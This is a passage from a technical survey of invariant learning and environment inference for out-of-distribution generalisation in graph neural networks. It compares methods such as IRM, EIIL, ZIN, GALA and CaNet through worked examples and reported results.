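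They also show that S can be more informative than C when the label causes S. This happens in the three-line example at E = 2, where predicting from X_sp leaves an error of 0.89, compared with 4 for X_inv. CIGA's second version requires the chosen subgraph to contain at least as much label information as the remainder, so it excludes the correct split in such cases.

Synergy matters for instance-level shifts because the cue c in the y = x · c example provides only synergistic information. A model that predicts from one part of the graph loses all of it if c is in the other part.

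Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, question whether a node has a single separable causal part. They argue that its stable part is hard to isolate because message passing constantly mixes it with its neighbours. A single invariance constraint on the whole graph may also suppress local structure that helps distinguish nearby nodes. Their method, which needs no environment labels, splits each node's representation into a component shared with its own class and a component that overlaps with other classes, and learns to reduce the second. They also trained two existing models on the well-connected nodes of the citation network Cora, with the poorly connected nodes as shifted data. The mutual information between representations and labels fluctuated throughout training, whereas without a shift it settled.

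*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARCE, which reweights learned features instead of selecting a subgraph. The training graphs must be divided into environments, but class labels are used only to train the final classifier. One network learns to reconstruct the graphs while an adversary learns to predict the environment from that network's representation, and training shrinks the directions in the representation that help the adversary. If a direction shrinks to a tenth of its length, the final classifier needs ten times the weight to get the same effect from it, which makes the usual penalty on that squared weight a hundred times larger.

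One of their experiments suggests that this may be enough because a network trained with ERM learns the causal features early but gives them too little weight. On Motif with a concept shift, the accuracy of ERM rose slowly from 35.4 to 73.0 per cent during training. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data gave 87.5 per cent as early as the tenth pass through the data.

### The argument for invariance and its premises

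The argument for these methods has four premises, although not every method needs the last:

- Some feature has a stable relation to the label.
- There are few environments, with many instances in each.
- The relation between spurious features and the label changes across environments.
- The same causal part serves all instances of a class.

A strong argument for invariance is that it can also handle shifts that differ between instances. If P(y | z) is constant for some feature z, a model that predicts from z alone can ignore every other change, whether it affects a whole site or a single page. In Colored MNIST, for example, a separate random draw for each picture determines whether its colour matches the label. The shape rule is equally accurate for pictures with matching and mismatched colours in every environment.

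A feature z is stable under instance-level shift if its relation to the label y is the same for every value of the shift variable s, so that P(y | z, s) = P(y | z). The training objectives test a weaker condition, because they only compare averages across environments. For example, suppose y = x · s, where x and s are each +1 or −1, and s takes each value half the time, independently of x, in every training environment. Then P(y | x) is one half in all of them, so x counts as invariant, even though its relation to y reverses from one instance to the next and P(y | x) will change as soon as the balance of s does.

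Evidence suggests that stable subgraphs, where they exist, help GNNs generalise. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) penalised GNNs for sensitivity to nodes marked as irrelevant using domain knowledge. They ordered the data by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the other three. Accuracy under these shifts improved significantly with the penalty.

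Their artificial data also show how easily an instance-level shift can damage a causal subgraph. The positive graphs contain triangles or pentagons, and the negative graphs are positive graphs with one edge removed from each of these motifs. If a shift drops edges at random, a positive graph may look exactly like a negative one. No other method could recover the lost information either, unless something else in the graph, such as unusually sparse links elsewhere, suggests that edges are missing.

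A defender can also count the cue as part of the invariant feature, since x and c together have a stable relation to y. IRM allows this because it restricts only the relation between features and label. But LECI penalises features that reveal the environment, and SCARCE shrinks them. If s = +1 is common at one university and rare at another, c reveals the environment, so LECI and SCARCE tend to suppress the cue the model needs.

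**Few environments with many instances.** Even when all shifts are shared, the theory requires many environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over from the training environments to all others if there are about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 environments. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they have no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models.

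If each instance has its own shift, treating every instance as an environment provides plenty of environments but only one observation of each. The V-REx penalty is then lower for the wrong rule, colour, than for shape. With one picture per environment, every error is 0 or 1, so a rule with an error rate of q has a variance of about q(1 − q). The shape rule is wrong on 25 per cent of the Colored MNIST training pictures and has a variance of 0.19, while the colour rule is wrong on 15 per cent and has a variance of 0.13. Small environments cause a milder form of the same problem. With two environments of 38 pictures each, chance alone gives the shape rule an average variance of about 0.0025, as large as the colour rule's true variance in the table.

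Two large groups are enough to serve as environments, without a separate one for each individual shift, as long as the reliability of colour differs between the groups. It can vary by any amount within each group.

**Spurious features that change across environments.** A spurious feature's reliability can vary between instances but average out to the same level in every environment. This would happen if every university had equal numbers of two kinds of page, and a word in the page template matched the label on all pages of one kind and 60 per cent of the other. The word would then match on 80 per cent of pages at every university, so neither a comparison between universities nor SCARCE's adversary would detect a problem. At a new university with only the less reliable kind, the match would fall to 60 per cent. A defender may reply that real sites rarely have identical mixtures, or propose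 dividing the pages by kind instead of by university. Dividing by kind requires knowing the kinds or inferring them, which is the purpose of environment inference.

**One causal part for each class.** GSAT's guarantee depends on this premise. Miao and colleagues prove that their objective selects the true causal subgraph if the label is an invertible function of it, apart from independent noise. Invertibility means that each label corresponds to only one causal subgraph. Their proof shows that the objective amounts to minimising

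(1 − β) · I(G; Y | G_S) + β · I(G; G_S | Y).

The left term is the label information that the chosen subgraph G_S does not contain, and the right term is, in effect, how much the chosen subgraphs vary within a class.

If each of two equally common classes has a single causal motif and the labels have no noise, choosing the motif makes both terms zero. If each class has two equally common motifs, the variety within a class is one bit, and the total at β = 0.5 is 0.5 bits. A spurious subgraph with two forms that matches the label on 95 per cent of training graphs has a total of 0.29 bits. Minimising the objective therefore selects the spurious subgraph, although it would select the causal motif if each class had only one.

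CIGA has a related difficulty because it uses the label in place of the causal factor. It trains the subgraphs of all active molecules to have similar representations, even when the molecules are active for different chemical reasons. One defence is that a flexible network can give two different motifs the same representation. IRM, V-REx and group DRO do not require active molecules to share a motif, since "contains either motif" can itself be an invariant feature. Training may still miss the rarer motifs.

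### Sample weights and overlapping groups

Two approaches distinguish between instances more finely than a split into a few environments does, without handling each instance entirely on its own. One weights the training instances so that features become uncorrelated. Suppose a dataset of graphs, each made of a motif attached to a base graph, has 40 houses on trees, 10 houses on wheels, 10 cycles on trees and 40 cycles on wheels, and the label is the motif. The base graph predicts the label correctly 80 per cent of the time. If each graph from the two rare combinations counts four times, each of the four combinations has a total weight of 40, and the base graph no longer helps predict the label.

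OOD-GNN, a 2021 method for graph classification, learns such weights without knowing the combinations or needing environment labels. It adjusts one weight per training graph until the dimensions of the learned representation are as close to independent as possible. The weights differ between instances only in training, and the finished model applies the same rule to every test graph. The method also needs examples of the rare combinations, because reweighting can't help if the training data contain no houses on wheels. Unequal weights also make estimates less precise. By a standard formula, estimates from the 100 weighted graphs in the example are about as precise as estimates from 64 equally weighted ones.

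Multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness, keeps the equal weights and checks calibration on many groups. Predicted probabilities must match actual frequencies within every group in a chosen collection:

E[(Y − f(X)) · h(X) | f(X)] = 0 for every h in the collection,

where h(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The groups may overlap, so a page with few links and unfamiliar vocabulary counts in both groups.

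Multicalibration can detect the problem with the template word. A model that relies on the word gives pages a probability of 0.8 at every university, which is correct on average at each one. If the less reliable kind of page tends to have few links, the model is overconfident on pages with few links, and multicalibration requires correcting this. The groups can also remain large. Ten yes-or-no properties define 20 overlapping groups but 1,024 separate combinations. If the properties are independent and evenly split, 10,000 pages give 5,000 for each group but about ten for each combination.

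Invariance across environments is a special case of multicalibration. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) let the function h depend on the label as well as the input and take any real value. For each environment they use the ratio h(x, y) = p_e(x, y)/p(x, y), which is large for instances that are more common there than in the pooled data. They prove that multicalibration over these ratios is equivalent to invariance across the environments, up to a small loss of accuracy when either holds only approximately. Multicalibration over additional functions h therefore requires more than invariance across the original environments.

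The collection of functions h cannot be made large enough to cover every individual shift. If h depends only on the input, the ideal predictor E[Y|X] always satisfies the condition, but a group containing a single page gives no reliable estimate of the required correction. If h can also depend on the label, there may be no useful solution. Wu and colleagues give the example h(x, y) = y, which requires the prediction to equal the label exactly, and this is impossible when labels are noisy. Someone still has to choose groups that are large enough to measure and that separate instances with different shifts.

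## Inferring environments when none are labelled

In environment inference, an algorithm takes pooled inputs and labels, with no record of their sources, and divides them into environments for an invariant learner to compare.

Source labels are often missing because someone has merged several collections into one. Even when they exist, they may be too coarse. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs, each with a background and a photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90 per cent of the cats are in water and 90 per cent of the dogs are on grass. Irma signed 90 per cent of the cat pictures in one environment and 10 per cent in the other, and Eric signed the rest. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is spurious, but the background appears invariant. Separating the pictures with the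 usual background from those with the unusual one would show that the background is spurious too.

### Splitting the data where a biased model errs

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the errors of an ordinary model to find such a split. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Freeze that model and give every training instance its own probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model's IRM penalty is as large as possible.
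3. Train a new model on the two inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

EIIL's second step keeps the model fixed and searches for environments that make the IRM penalty large, whereas in IRM the environments are given and the model is trained to make the penalty small.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model learns to predict the label from colour. For a rule that uses only colour, the split that most violates invariance puts the pictures whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The colour rule is always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while the shape rule is right for 75 per cent of pictures in both. IRM reached 68.4 per cent test accuracy with these inferred environments and 65.5 per cent with the original ones. ERM reached 13.8 per cent.

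EIIL also raised worst-group accuracy on the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, from 60.3 per cent with ERM to 78.7 per cent. Group DRO, which was given the true groups, reached 84.6 per cent. The inferred environments worked better here when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early. They suspect this is because ERM relies most on easy features, such as background colour, at the start of training.

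EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. With less than 10 per cent noise, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM learns shape and does well, while EIIL treats shape as the bias to remove and fails. A hand-coded colour rule worked as the reference at every noise level, but writing one requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. Some experiments also used group labels indirectly. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6 to 67.0 per cent, but Creager and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on validation data.

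### Alternating between environments and features

EIIL infers the environments once, whereas Liu and colleagues' heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) keeps revising them. HRM revises them because the learner needs the spurious features to find useful environments, and the environments to find the spurious features. It starts with a rough guess and alternates between two modules.

The clustering module groups instances by the relation between the label y and the features ψ that the method currently regards as spurious. At the start, ψ contains every feature. Each cluster j has its own predictor f_j, and the module assumes that y follows a normal distribution around f_j(ψ). It then alternates between assigning instances to clusters and refitting the predictors, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. The probability that an instance belongs to cluster j is

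q_j · h_j(ψ, y) / Σ_k q_k · h_k(ψ, y),

where q_j is the cluster's share of the data and h_j is the normal density. Suppose that two equally large clusters have the predictors f_1(ψ) = ψ and f_2(ψ) = −ψ, with a standard deviation of 1. An instance with ψ = 1 and y = 0.8 is much closer to the first prediction, and belongs to that cluster with a probability of 83 per cent.

The prediction module treats the clusters as environments. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, favouring features that reduce the loss and penalising differences in the loss gradient between environments. Features that keep a high weight count as invariant. The clustering module then regroups the data using the remaining features, which should produce more distinct environments.

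This version selects among the original features, so it suits tabular data better than images. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the alternation to the internal features of a neural network. Both versions assume that spurious features vary more between clusters in how they relate to the label than invariant features do.

### Two explanations for the same data

Such assumptions are unavoidable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with a label Y and two features, X1 and X2, all of which are 0 or 1. Each value of Y is equally common, and the pooled data have these probabilities:

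| Case | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = Y and X2 = Y | 0.6375 | 0.75 × 0.85 |
| X1 = Y and X2 ≠ Y | 0.1125 | 0.75 × 0.15 |
| X1 ≠ Y and X2 = Y | 0.2125 | 0.25 × 0.85 |
| X1 ≠ Y and X2 ≠ Y | 0.0375 | 0.25 × 0.15 |

Two different processes, each with two equally large environments, produce exactly this table:

- **X1 is invariant.** The label equals X1 in 75 per cent of instances in both environments. X2 matches the label in 80 per cent of instances in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, which averages 85.
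- **X2 is invariant.** The label equals X2 in 85 per cent of instances in both environments. X1 matches the label in 80 per cent of instances in one environment and 70 per cent in the other, which averages 75.

Someone who knows the environments can tell the two processes apart by checking which feature matches the label at a constant rate across environments. Without that knowledge, the processes are indistinguishable at any sample size. If X1 is shape and X2 is colour, the process with X1 invariant is standard Colored MNIST.

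Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any pooled distribution P(X, Y) from such a causal process, there is another process with the same pooled distribution, whose invariant features include at least one that was spurious in the original. The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factorised in any order. With invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s,

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s).

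From left to right, this describes a process that draws the spurious features, generates the label from them, and then adds the features that used to be invariant.

Environment inference can still succeed under the theorem, but only with some assumption beyond the input-label pairs, such as that ERM learns the spurious feature first. The theorem also leaves open how plausible each explanation is. Most people would find it odd for ink colour to determine a digit's label, but they would be relying on knowledge about digits, not on the table. The general proof reproduces only the pooled distribution. Unlike the example, it does not construct separate environments for the alternative process, so knowledge about how the environments differ might rule out some alternatives.

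Lin and colleagues then built the unusual version, in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious. In the test data for both versions, the spurious feature matches the label in only 10 per cent of pictures. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Uses true environments | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

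ERM relies on colour in both versions because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. EIIL treats colour as the bias in both versions and relies on shape. Each method relies on the right feature in only one version. Only IRM, which has the environment labels, does well in both.

### Side information and its two conditions

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, needs side information Z about each instance, such as the time or place of recording. A function ρ(Z) gives each instance a share in each of K environments, and the objective is

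min over Φ, w and max over ρ, w_1, …, w_K of R(w, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [R_k(w, Φ) − R_k(w_k, Φ)].

Here Φ selects the features, w is a classifier shared by all environments, and w_k is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. R is the loss on all the data and R_k is environment k's contribution to it. The bracket is therefore the amount by which environment k's loss would fall if it had its own classifier. If Φ contains only invariant features, separate classifiers do not reduce the loss. Φ and w are chosen to minimise the objective, while ρ is chosen to give the split with the largest reduction.

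For flexible classifiers trained with the logarithmic loss, the total saving is

H(Y | Φ) − H(Y | Φ, ρ(Z)),

where H(Y | A) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains when A is known. The next table gives the values for the process in which X1 is invariant.

| Features used | Loss | Saving, true environments | Saving, split by whether X1 = Y |
|---|---|---|---|
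| X1 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |
| X2 | 0.610 | 0.014 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.511 | 0.012 | 0.511 |

If Z reveals the true environments, a λ of 30 gives totals of 0.81 for X1, 1.04 for X2 and 0.88 for both, so the objective selects X1. The reductions in loss are so small that λ has to be above about 24 for the objective to select X1.

Two conditions on Z make the method reliable:

- **Invariance is preserved.** For every possible ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v), so no split makes the invariant features look unstable.
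- **Spurious features can be distinguished.** For each spurious feature, some ρ produces a saving of at least a fixed amount C > 0.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when Φ either keeps or drops each feature, the classifiers are flexible enough, every feature adds some information about the label, and adding a feature cannot make another feature's penalty vanish. For a suitable λ, the objective then selects exactly the invariant features.

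Under similar assumptions, the conditions are also necessary for this objective, though other methods may not need the same kind of Z. If some split makes the invariant features look unstable, a large λ removes at least some of them. If no split exposes a particular spurious feature, including it improves the predictions without adding a penalty, so optimising the objective keeps it. Lin and colleagues extend the sufficiency result to linear mixtures of features but give no guarantee for general nonlinear networks.

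In causal terms, Z should be connected to the spurious features but give no information about Y once the direct causes of Y are known. Z should therefore not be a direct cause or a direct effect of Y.

### What happens when every instance has its own weight

Instance-level shifts seem to call for a separate environment weight for each instance. But if the algorithm can choose these weights freely, it can split the instances into environments by label.

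The last column of the table shows what happens when all instances with X1 = Y are put in one environment and all those with X1 ≠ Y in the other. Within each environment, X1 determines the label, so H(Y | X1) falls from 0.811 bits to 0. Training a separate classifier for each environment therefore eliminates the entire loss, and the invariant feature, X1, receives a large penalty. The spurious feature, X2, receives no penalty because it matches the label in 85 per cent of instances in both environments.

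An unrestricted ρ can do even more damage. It can put all instances with Y = 1 in one environment and all those with Y = 0 in the other, so that the environment alone gives the label away. The saving is then H(Y | Φ) for every choice of features, and the objective becomes

(1 + λ) · H(Y | Φ).

This is the ERM loss times a constant, so the invariance penalty no longer affects which features are selected. Lin and colleagues prove in a corollary that the first condition fails whenever ρ can encode the label, the input-label pair or the index of the training instance. EIIL is an example of the last case because it has one free probability per instance.

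Creager and colleagues had already noted that splitting the data by label maximally violates invariance. EIIL avoids the collapse to ERM because it selects the split once, against a frozen model. Its success on Colored MNIST also depends on the form of the penalty. A measure that compares the environments' average labels at each output of the colour rule scores the split by label as high as the useful split by whether colour matches label. The IRM penalty, however, tests only whether multiplying all outputs by a common number would reduce the loss. Among pictures with the same label, a larger multiplier lowers the loss on the 85 per cent that the colour rule gets right and raises it on the 15 per cent it gets wrong. These effects cancel exactly if the rule's probabilities are accurate, so the split by label has no penalty and EIIL ranks the useful split higher.

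Lin and colleagues tested different choices of Z on artificial data in which the reliability of the spurious feature varies along one of two map coordinates. The last column gives the percentage accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

| Information used for the split | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3 |
| Relevant coordinate | 77.2 |
| Irrelevant coordinate | 16.8 |
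| Inputs X | 26.0 |
| Inputs and label (X, Y) | 58.9 |

ERM scored 16.6 on the same data. ZIN scored about the same when given the irrelevant coordinate, which violates the second condition. With (X, Y) as input instead, ZIN did about as well as EIIL, which scored 58.7. ZIN probably still beat ERM in this case because its practical algorithm, like EIIL, fixes the split before the final round of training.

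Making every instance a separate environment does not solve the problem either. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) studies environments that vary continuously, for example over time, and proves that V-REx can miss the invariant feature with probability at least 1/4 when each environment contains a single instance.

Instances can still have individual weights if the weights depend on suitable side information. ZIN's function ρ can give two pages from one university different weights if, say, they were last edited in different years. But in the example y = x · c, using the cue c only as side information does not work. With Z = c and a predictor that uses only x, the uncertainty about y falls from one bit to zero within each environment, so ZIN penalises x. If the predictor can also use c, it makes no errors and incurs no penalty. A cue that changes the meaning of other features therefore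 has to be an input to the predictor.

### How well side information works

When Z meets the conditions, ZIN can match a method that has the true environments. In one artificial data set, the spurious feature matches the label in 99.9 per cent of instances in the first half of the period and 70 per cent in the second. ZIN used the time of each instance as Z and reached 85.4 per cent accuracy in the worst test environment, while IRM with the true environments reached 85.5. ERM reached 57.3, HRM 50.0 (no better than guessing) and EIIL 16.8. Lin and colleagues suggest that EIIL's reference model may have learned both features instead of only the spurious one.

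On the CelebA photographs, the models had to recognise smiling, which the researchers had correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN was not given gender but could use up to seven other annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6 per cent with one annotation, the same as ERM, and rose to 63.5 with four and 67.3 with all seven. EIIL reached 50.5, and IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0.

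Some of the annotations, such as blond hair, are related to gender and may have helped ZIN reconstruct it. Others may not meet the conditions. For example, smiling lifts the cheeks, so "high cheekbones" may be an effect of the label, which the first condition excludes. The higher scores show that the extra annotations helped in practice, but not that all of them met the conditions.

In a test on satellite data, a poor choice of Z made ZIN less accurate. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise types of land cover outside Africa and tested them in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1 per cent accuracy with location as Z, but 62.5 per cent with climate variables, which carry information about the land cover itself. With location, ZIN did only slightly better than EIIL, which reached 64.8 per cent without side information. ERM reached 58.3 per cent.

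### The same limit for graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar impossibility result for graphs in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* Each graph contains a causal piece, which disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, and a spurious piece, whose rate varies. Suppose the causal piece disagrees in 20 per cent of graphs, and the spurious piece in 10 per cent in one environment and 30 per cent in another of equal size. Both pieces then disagree in 20 per cent of the pooled graphs. Swapping which piece is causal leaves the pooled data unchanged, so any algorithm given only the pooled data must fail in one of the two cases.

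Generating new environments can also erase the causal signal it is meant to strengthen. DIR and a related method, GREA, combine pieces of different graphs and give each new graph the label of the one that supplied the supposed causal piece. If the model has misidentified the spurious piece as causal, each new graph pairs a spurious piece and its old label with a random causal piece, so the true causal piece does not match the label half the time.

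Chen and colleagues add two assumptions. Variation sufficiency requires every spurious subgraph to change its relation to the label between at least two training environments. Variation consistency requires that the causal and spurious parts are never equally strongly related to the label. This is meant to ensure that whichever part is more strongly related in one environment is more strongly related in all of them.

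Variation consistency alone does not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although it has been said to. In the process where X1 is invariant, X1 has an error rate of 25 per cent and X2 has error rates of 20 and 10 per cent in the two environments, so the spurious feature is stronger in both. In the process where X2 is invariant, X2 has an error rate of 15 per cent and X1 has error rates of 20 and 30 per cent, so the invariant feature is stronger in both. Both processes satisfy both assumptions and still have the same pooled distribution.

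The guarantee for Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, must therefore rest on another condition in their theorem, about how the training graphs are divided. GALA first trains an assistant model with ERM, then separates the graphs this model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. Suppose most houses in the training data come with a grid and most cycles with a hexagon. The assistant learns to classify graphs with grids as houses and graphs with hexagons as cycles, so it classifies houses with grids correctly but misclassifies houses with hexagons. Within each class, GALA then selects the subgraphs that are most similar across the correctly classified and misclassified graphs. In this example it should select the house, because that is all a house with a grid and a house with a hexagon have in common.

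The theorem also requires that, within a class, the spurious subgraphs in the two groups share no information. This amounts to assuming that the assistant's errors separate the spurious variation from the causal part. Lin and colleagues' two processes produce the same pooled data and therefore the same division, so the condition cannot hold for both.

The following results, in per cent, are for artificial graphs with three classes. The first two columns show how strongly each piece is related to the label. GIL infers environments for graphs, and CIGA compares subgraphs within a class without an assistant.

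| Causal piece | Spurious piece | ERM | GIL | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.7 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 72.5 |

GALA makes little difference when the causal piece is stronger, but a large difference when the spurious piece is stronger. Lin and colleagues swapped the roles of colour and shape, but none of these tests swaps the roles of the two pieces. If the piece with a strength of 0.9 were causal and the one with 0.8 spurious, the pooled training data could be the same as in the third row, and GALA would learn the same rule, which would now be wrong. On six sets of drug molecules, GALA outperformed ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points, often close to the variation between runs. On a graph version of Colored MNIST, its accuracy was 68.9 per cent, compared with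 21.6 per cent for ERM.

GALA uses its assistant only to divide the training graphs, whereas AIA (adversarial invariant augmentation) alters them. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Zeng and Gan, 2025) describes AIA as a method that addresses covariate shifts by perturbing the parts of a graph it classifies as irrelevant to the label.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) avoids environment labels by assuming instead that causal subgraphs shift less between environments than the rest of the graph. The paper justifies this on the grounds that molecules have a limited and stable set of functional groups, while their other parts vary widely. This assumption is least convincing when molecules in the same class owe their activity to different structures, because the mix of causal subgraphs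 may then shift as well.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, look for ZIN's side information among the inputs. Their method, TIVA, splits the data using features that are independent of the label Y. A lemma justifies this under the standard assumption of faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only if the causal diagram implies it. A feature independent of Y then cannot be an effect of Y. Any variable that is not an effect of Y gives no further information about Y once the direct causes are known, so ZIN's first condition holds. Unlike that condition, independence from Y can be checked without knowing the invariant features.

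TIVA does not contradict Lin and colleagues' theorem, because it assumes that some features are independent of the label Y and that these features expose every spurious feature. In the example with X1 and X2, both features are related to Y, so TIVA's guarantee does not apply. A network that learns its own features might still find one that is independent of Y, which is whether X1 equals X2. Splitting by this feature would be a mistake, because together with X1 it determines X2. The split therefore lowers H(Y | X1) from 0.811 to 0.511 bits and penalises X1, the invariant feature. Faithfulness also fails for the cue in y = x · c, which helps to cause y but is independent of it.

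TIVA had mixed results. On CelebA, the version that learns features reached 60.3 per cent worst-case accuracy without any annotations, above ERM and EIIL but below ZIN with all seven annotations. The version that selects among existing features reached 45.7 per cent, slightly below ERM. On the satellite data, both versions reached about 68.3 per cent, higher than ZIN with location.

Several later results assume known environments, but they also show how much an inferred split must achieve. In an example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), one feature alone and a pair of features both look invariant across two environments, and only a third environment rules out the pair. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) shows that the correct set of features is identifiable if omitting a true feature or adding a spurious one breaks invariance, and if spurious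 features do not exactly compensate for missing true ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that too little diversity among environments makes it statistically impossible to recover the invariant features. Its main criterion requires each direction in which spurious features can vary to show up in some difference between environments.

Even diverse environments may leave more than one invariant set of features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) points out that a set containing all direct causes of Y stays invariant when other features that are not effects of Y are added. The direct causes are the smallest such set, and identifying them takes two further conditions on the environments. An algorithm that infers environments must therefore find a split that is varied enough to expose the spurious features without following the label.

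Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, extend the problem to hidden environments that differ between users. In their model of a recommender system, each user's environment affects some preferences and leaves others stable. They prove that records of users' choices do not determine these environments, even with unlimited data. For example, doubling every value of the environment variable and halving its effect would leave every prediction unchanged. The model could also mix the stable preferences with the affected ones and undo the mixing in its last stage, so the records do not determine which preferences are stable either.

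Their method, CILER, resolves this by using observed information about each user, the context, and restricting the model. The context determines the parameters of a distribution over hidden environments, and the environment affects preferences through a polynomial whose coefficients also depend on the context. If the contexts vary enough and the model is correct, the data determine the sensitive preferences up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. CILER then averages its predictions over the environments that are plausible for the user. It ranked first among 14 methods on all 12 measures across three data sets, with gains of up to 25.6 per cent over the best alternative.

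The guarantee still holds if the mix of user contexts changes after training, as long as the relation between context and hidden environment stays the same. It does not cover users whose context lies outside the range of the training data.

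## Inferring a separate environment for each node or graph

CILER can infer an environment for each user because it has a separate record of the user's context. Most graph data have no such record, so methods have to infer a node's environment from the graph itself.

A GNN with L layers predicts a node's label from its ego-graph, meaning the nodes within L steps, their features and the links among them. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention*, give the example of predicting whether a user of a social network likes basketball. A user whose friends love sports is more likely to like basketball in any network. Having young friends predicts a liking for basketball only in a university network, where young people and basketball players are both common, and not on LinkedIn. Young friends are also evidence that the user belongs to the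 university network, so the same part of the ego-graph is both a spurious feature and a clue to the environment.

To handle the dependence between linked nodes, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, treat one large graph as a collection of ego-graphs with one label each. They assume that a node's label depends only on its ego-graph G_v and the environment e:

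P(Y | G, e) = Π_v P(y_v | G_v, e).

Once the graph is fixed, the labels count as independent draws. This assumption is convenient but not quite realistic, because linked nodes often have related labels for reasons their features do not capture.

### Generated environments

Explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation (EERM), by Wu, Yan and colleagues, generates new environments for the whole graph and does not yet infer one for each node. Node-level training data often consist of a single graph, so a method like V-REx has no separate environments to compare. EERM therefore trains K generators, each of which adds or deletes a limited number of edges to make an altered copy of the graph with the same labels. As in V-REx, the GNN minimises a combination of the average and the variance of its losses on the copies, while the generators are trained to maximise the variance. Because an edge is either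 present or absent, the generators cannot be trained with ordinary gradients, so EERM uses reinforcement learning with the variance as the reward.

A linear example in the paper shows the purpose of the variance term. Each node's label is the average of a first feature over its neighbourhood, plus noise with variance 1. A second feature is the average of the neighbourhood's labels, plus noise with variance 1 and an environment-dependent disturbance with variance σ². Minimising the average loss puts a weight of 1/(2 + σ²) on the second, spurious feature, which is 1/3 when σ² = 1. This weight grows as the environments become more similar. The variance of the risks is zero only if the weight is zero.

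When trained on the German Twitch network, EERM outperformed ERM in most tests on five other networks, by up to 7.0 per cent. On Arxiv, a citation network of papers in 40 subject areas, the training papers were from before 2011. EERM raised accuracy on papers from 2018 to 2020 from 36.7 to 39.0 per cent with one type of GNN and from 41.5 to 44.9 per cent with another. On Facebook networks from American universities, it beat ERM in eight of nine comparisons, but ERM's accuracy was only 50 to 56 per cent on this two-class task. On Elliptic, where the task is to detect illicit Bitcoin transactions in a network, EERM raised the F1 score by about 10 per cent on average. These comparisons test the generators and the variance penalty together, so they do not show how much the generated environments contribute.

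Like V-REx, EERM compares only average losses, so it misses an edit's effects when they cancel out across nodes. Detecting these effects requires a separate environment for each node.

### CaNet's causal argument

CaNet, a method by Wu, Nie and colleagues, gives each node its own distribution over K pseudo-environments. Its causal diagram has arrows from the hidden environment E to both the ego-graph G and the label Y, and an arrow from G to Y. E is a confounder, a common cause that can make G and Y related even where G has no effect on Y.

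An ordinary predictor learns

P(Y | G) = Σ_e P(e | G) · P(Y | G, e).

CaNet aims instead at the distribution that would result from setting the ego-graph by intervention, written do(G), which removes the arrow from E to G:

P(Y | do(G)) = Σ_e P(e) · P(Y | G, e).

Suppose half of the users come from the university network and half from LinkedIn. In the university network, 90 per cent have mostly young friends and 60 per cent like basketball. On LinkedIn, 10 per cent have mostly young friends and 20 per cent like basketball. Within each network, the friends' age makes no difference to whether a user likes basketball. The ordinary formula gives a user with young friends a 56 per cent chance of liking basketball and other users 24 per cent. The intervention formula gives everyone 40 per cent, which removes the spurious relation. However, 56 and 24 per cent are the better predictions as long as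 the mix of users stays the same.

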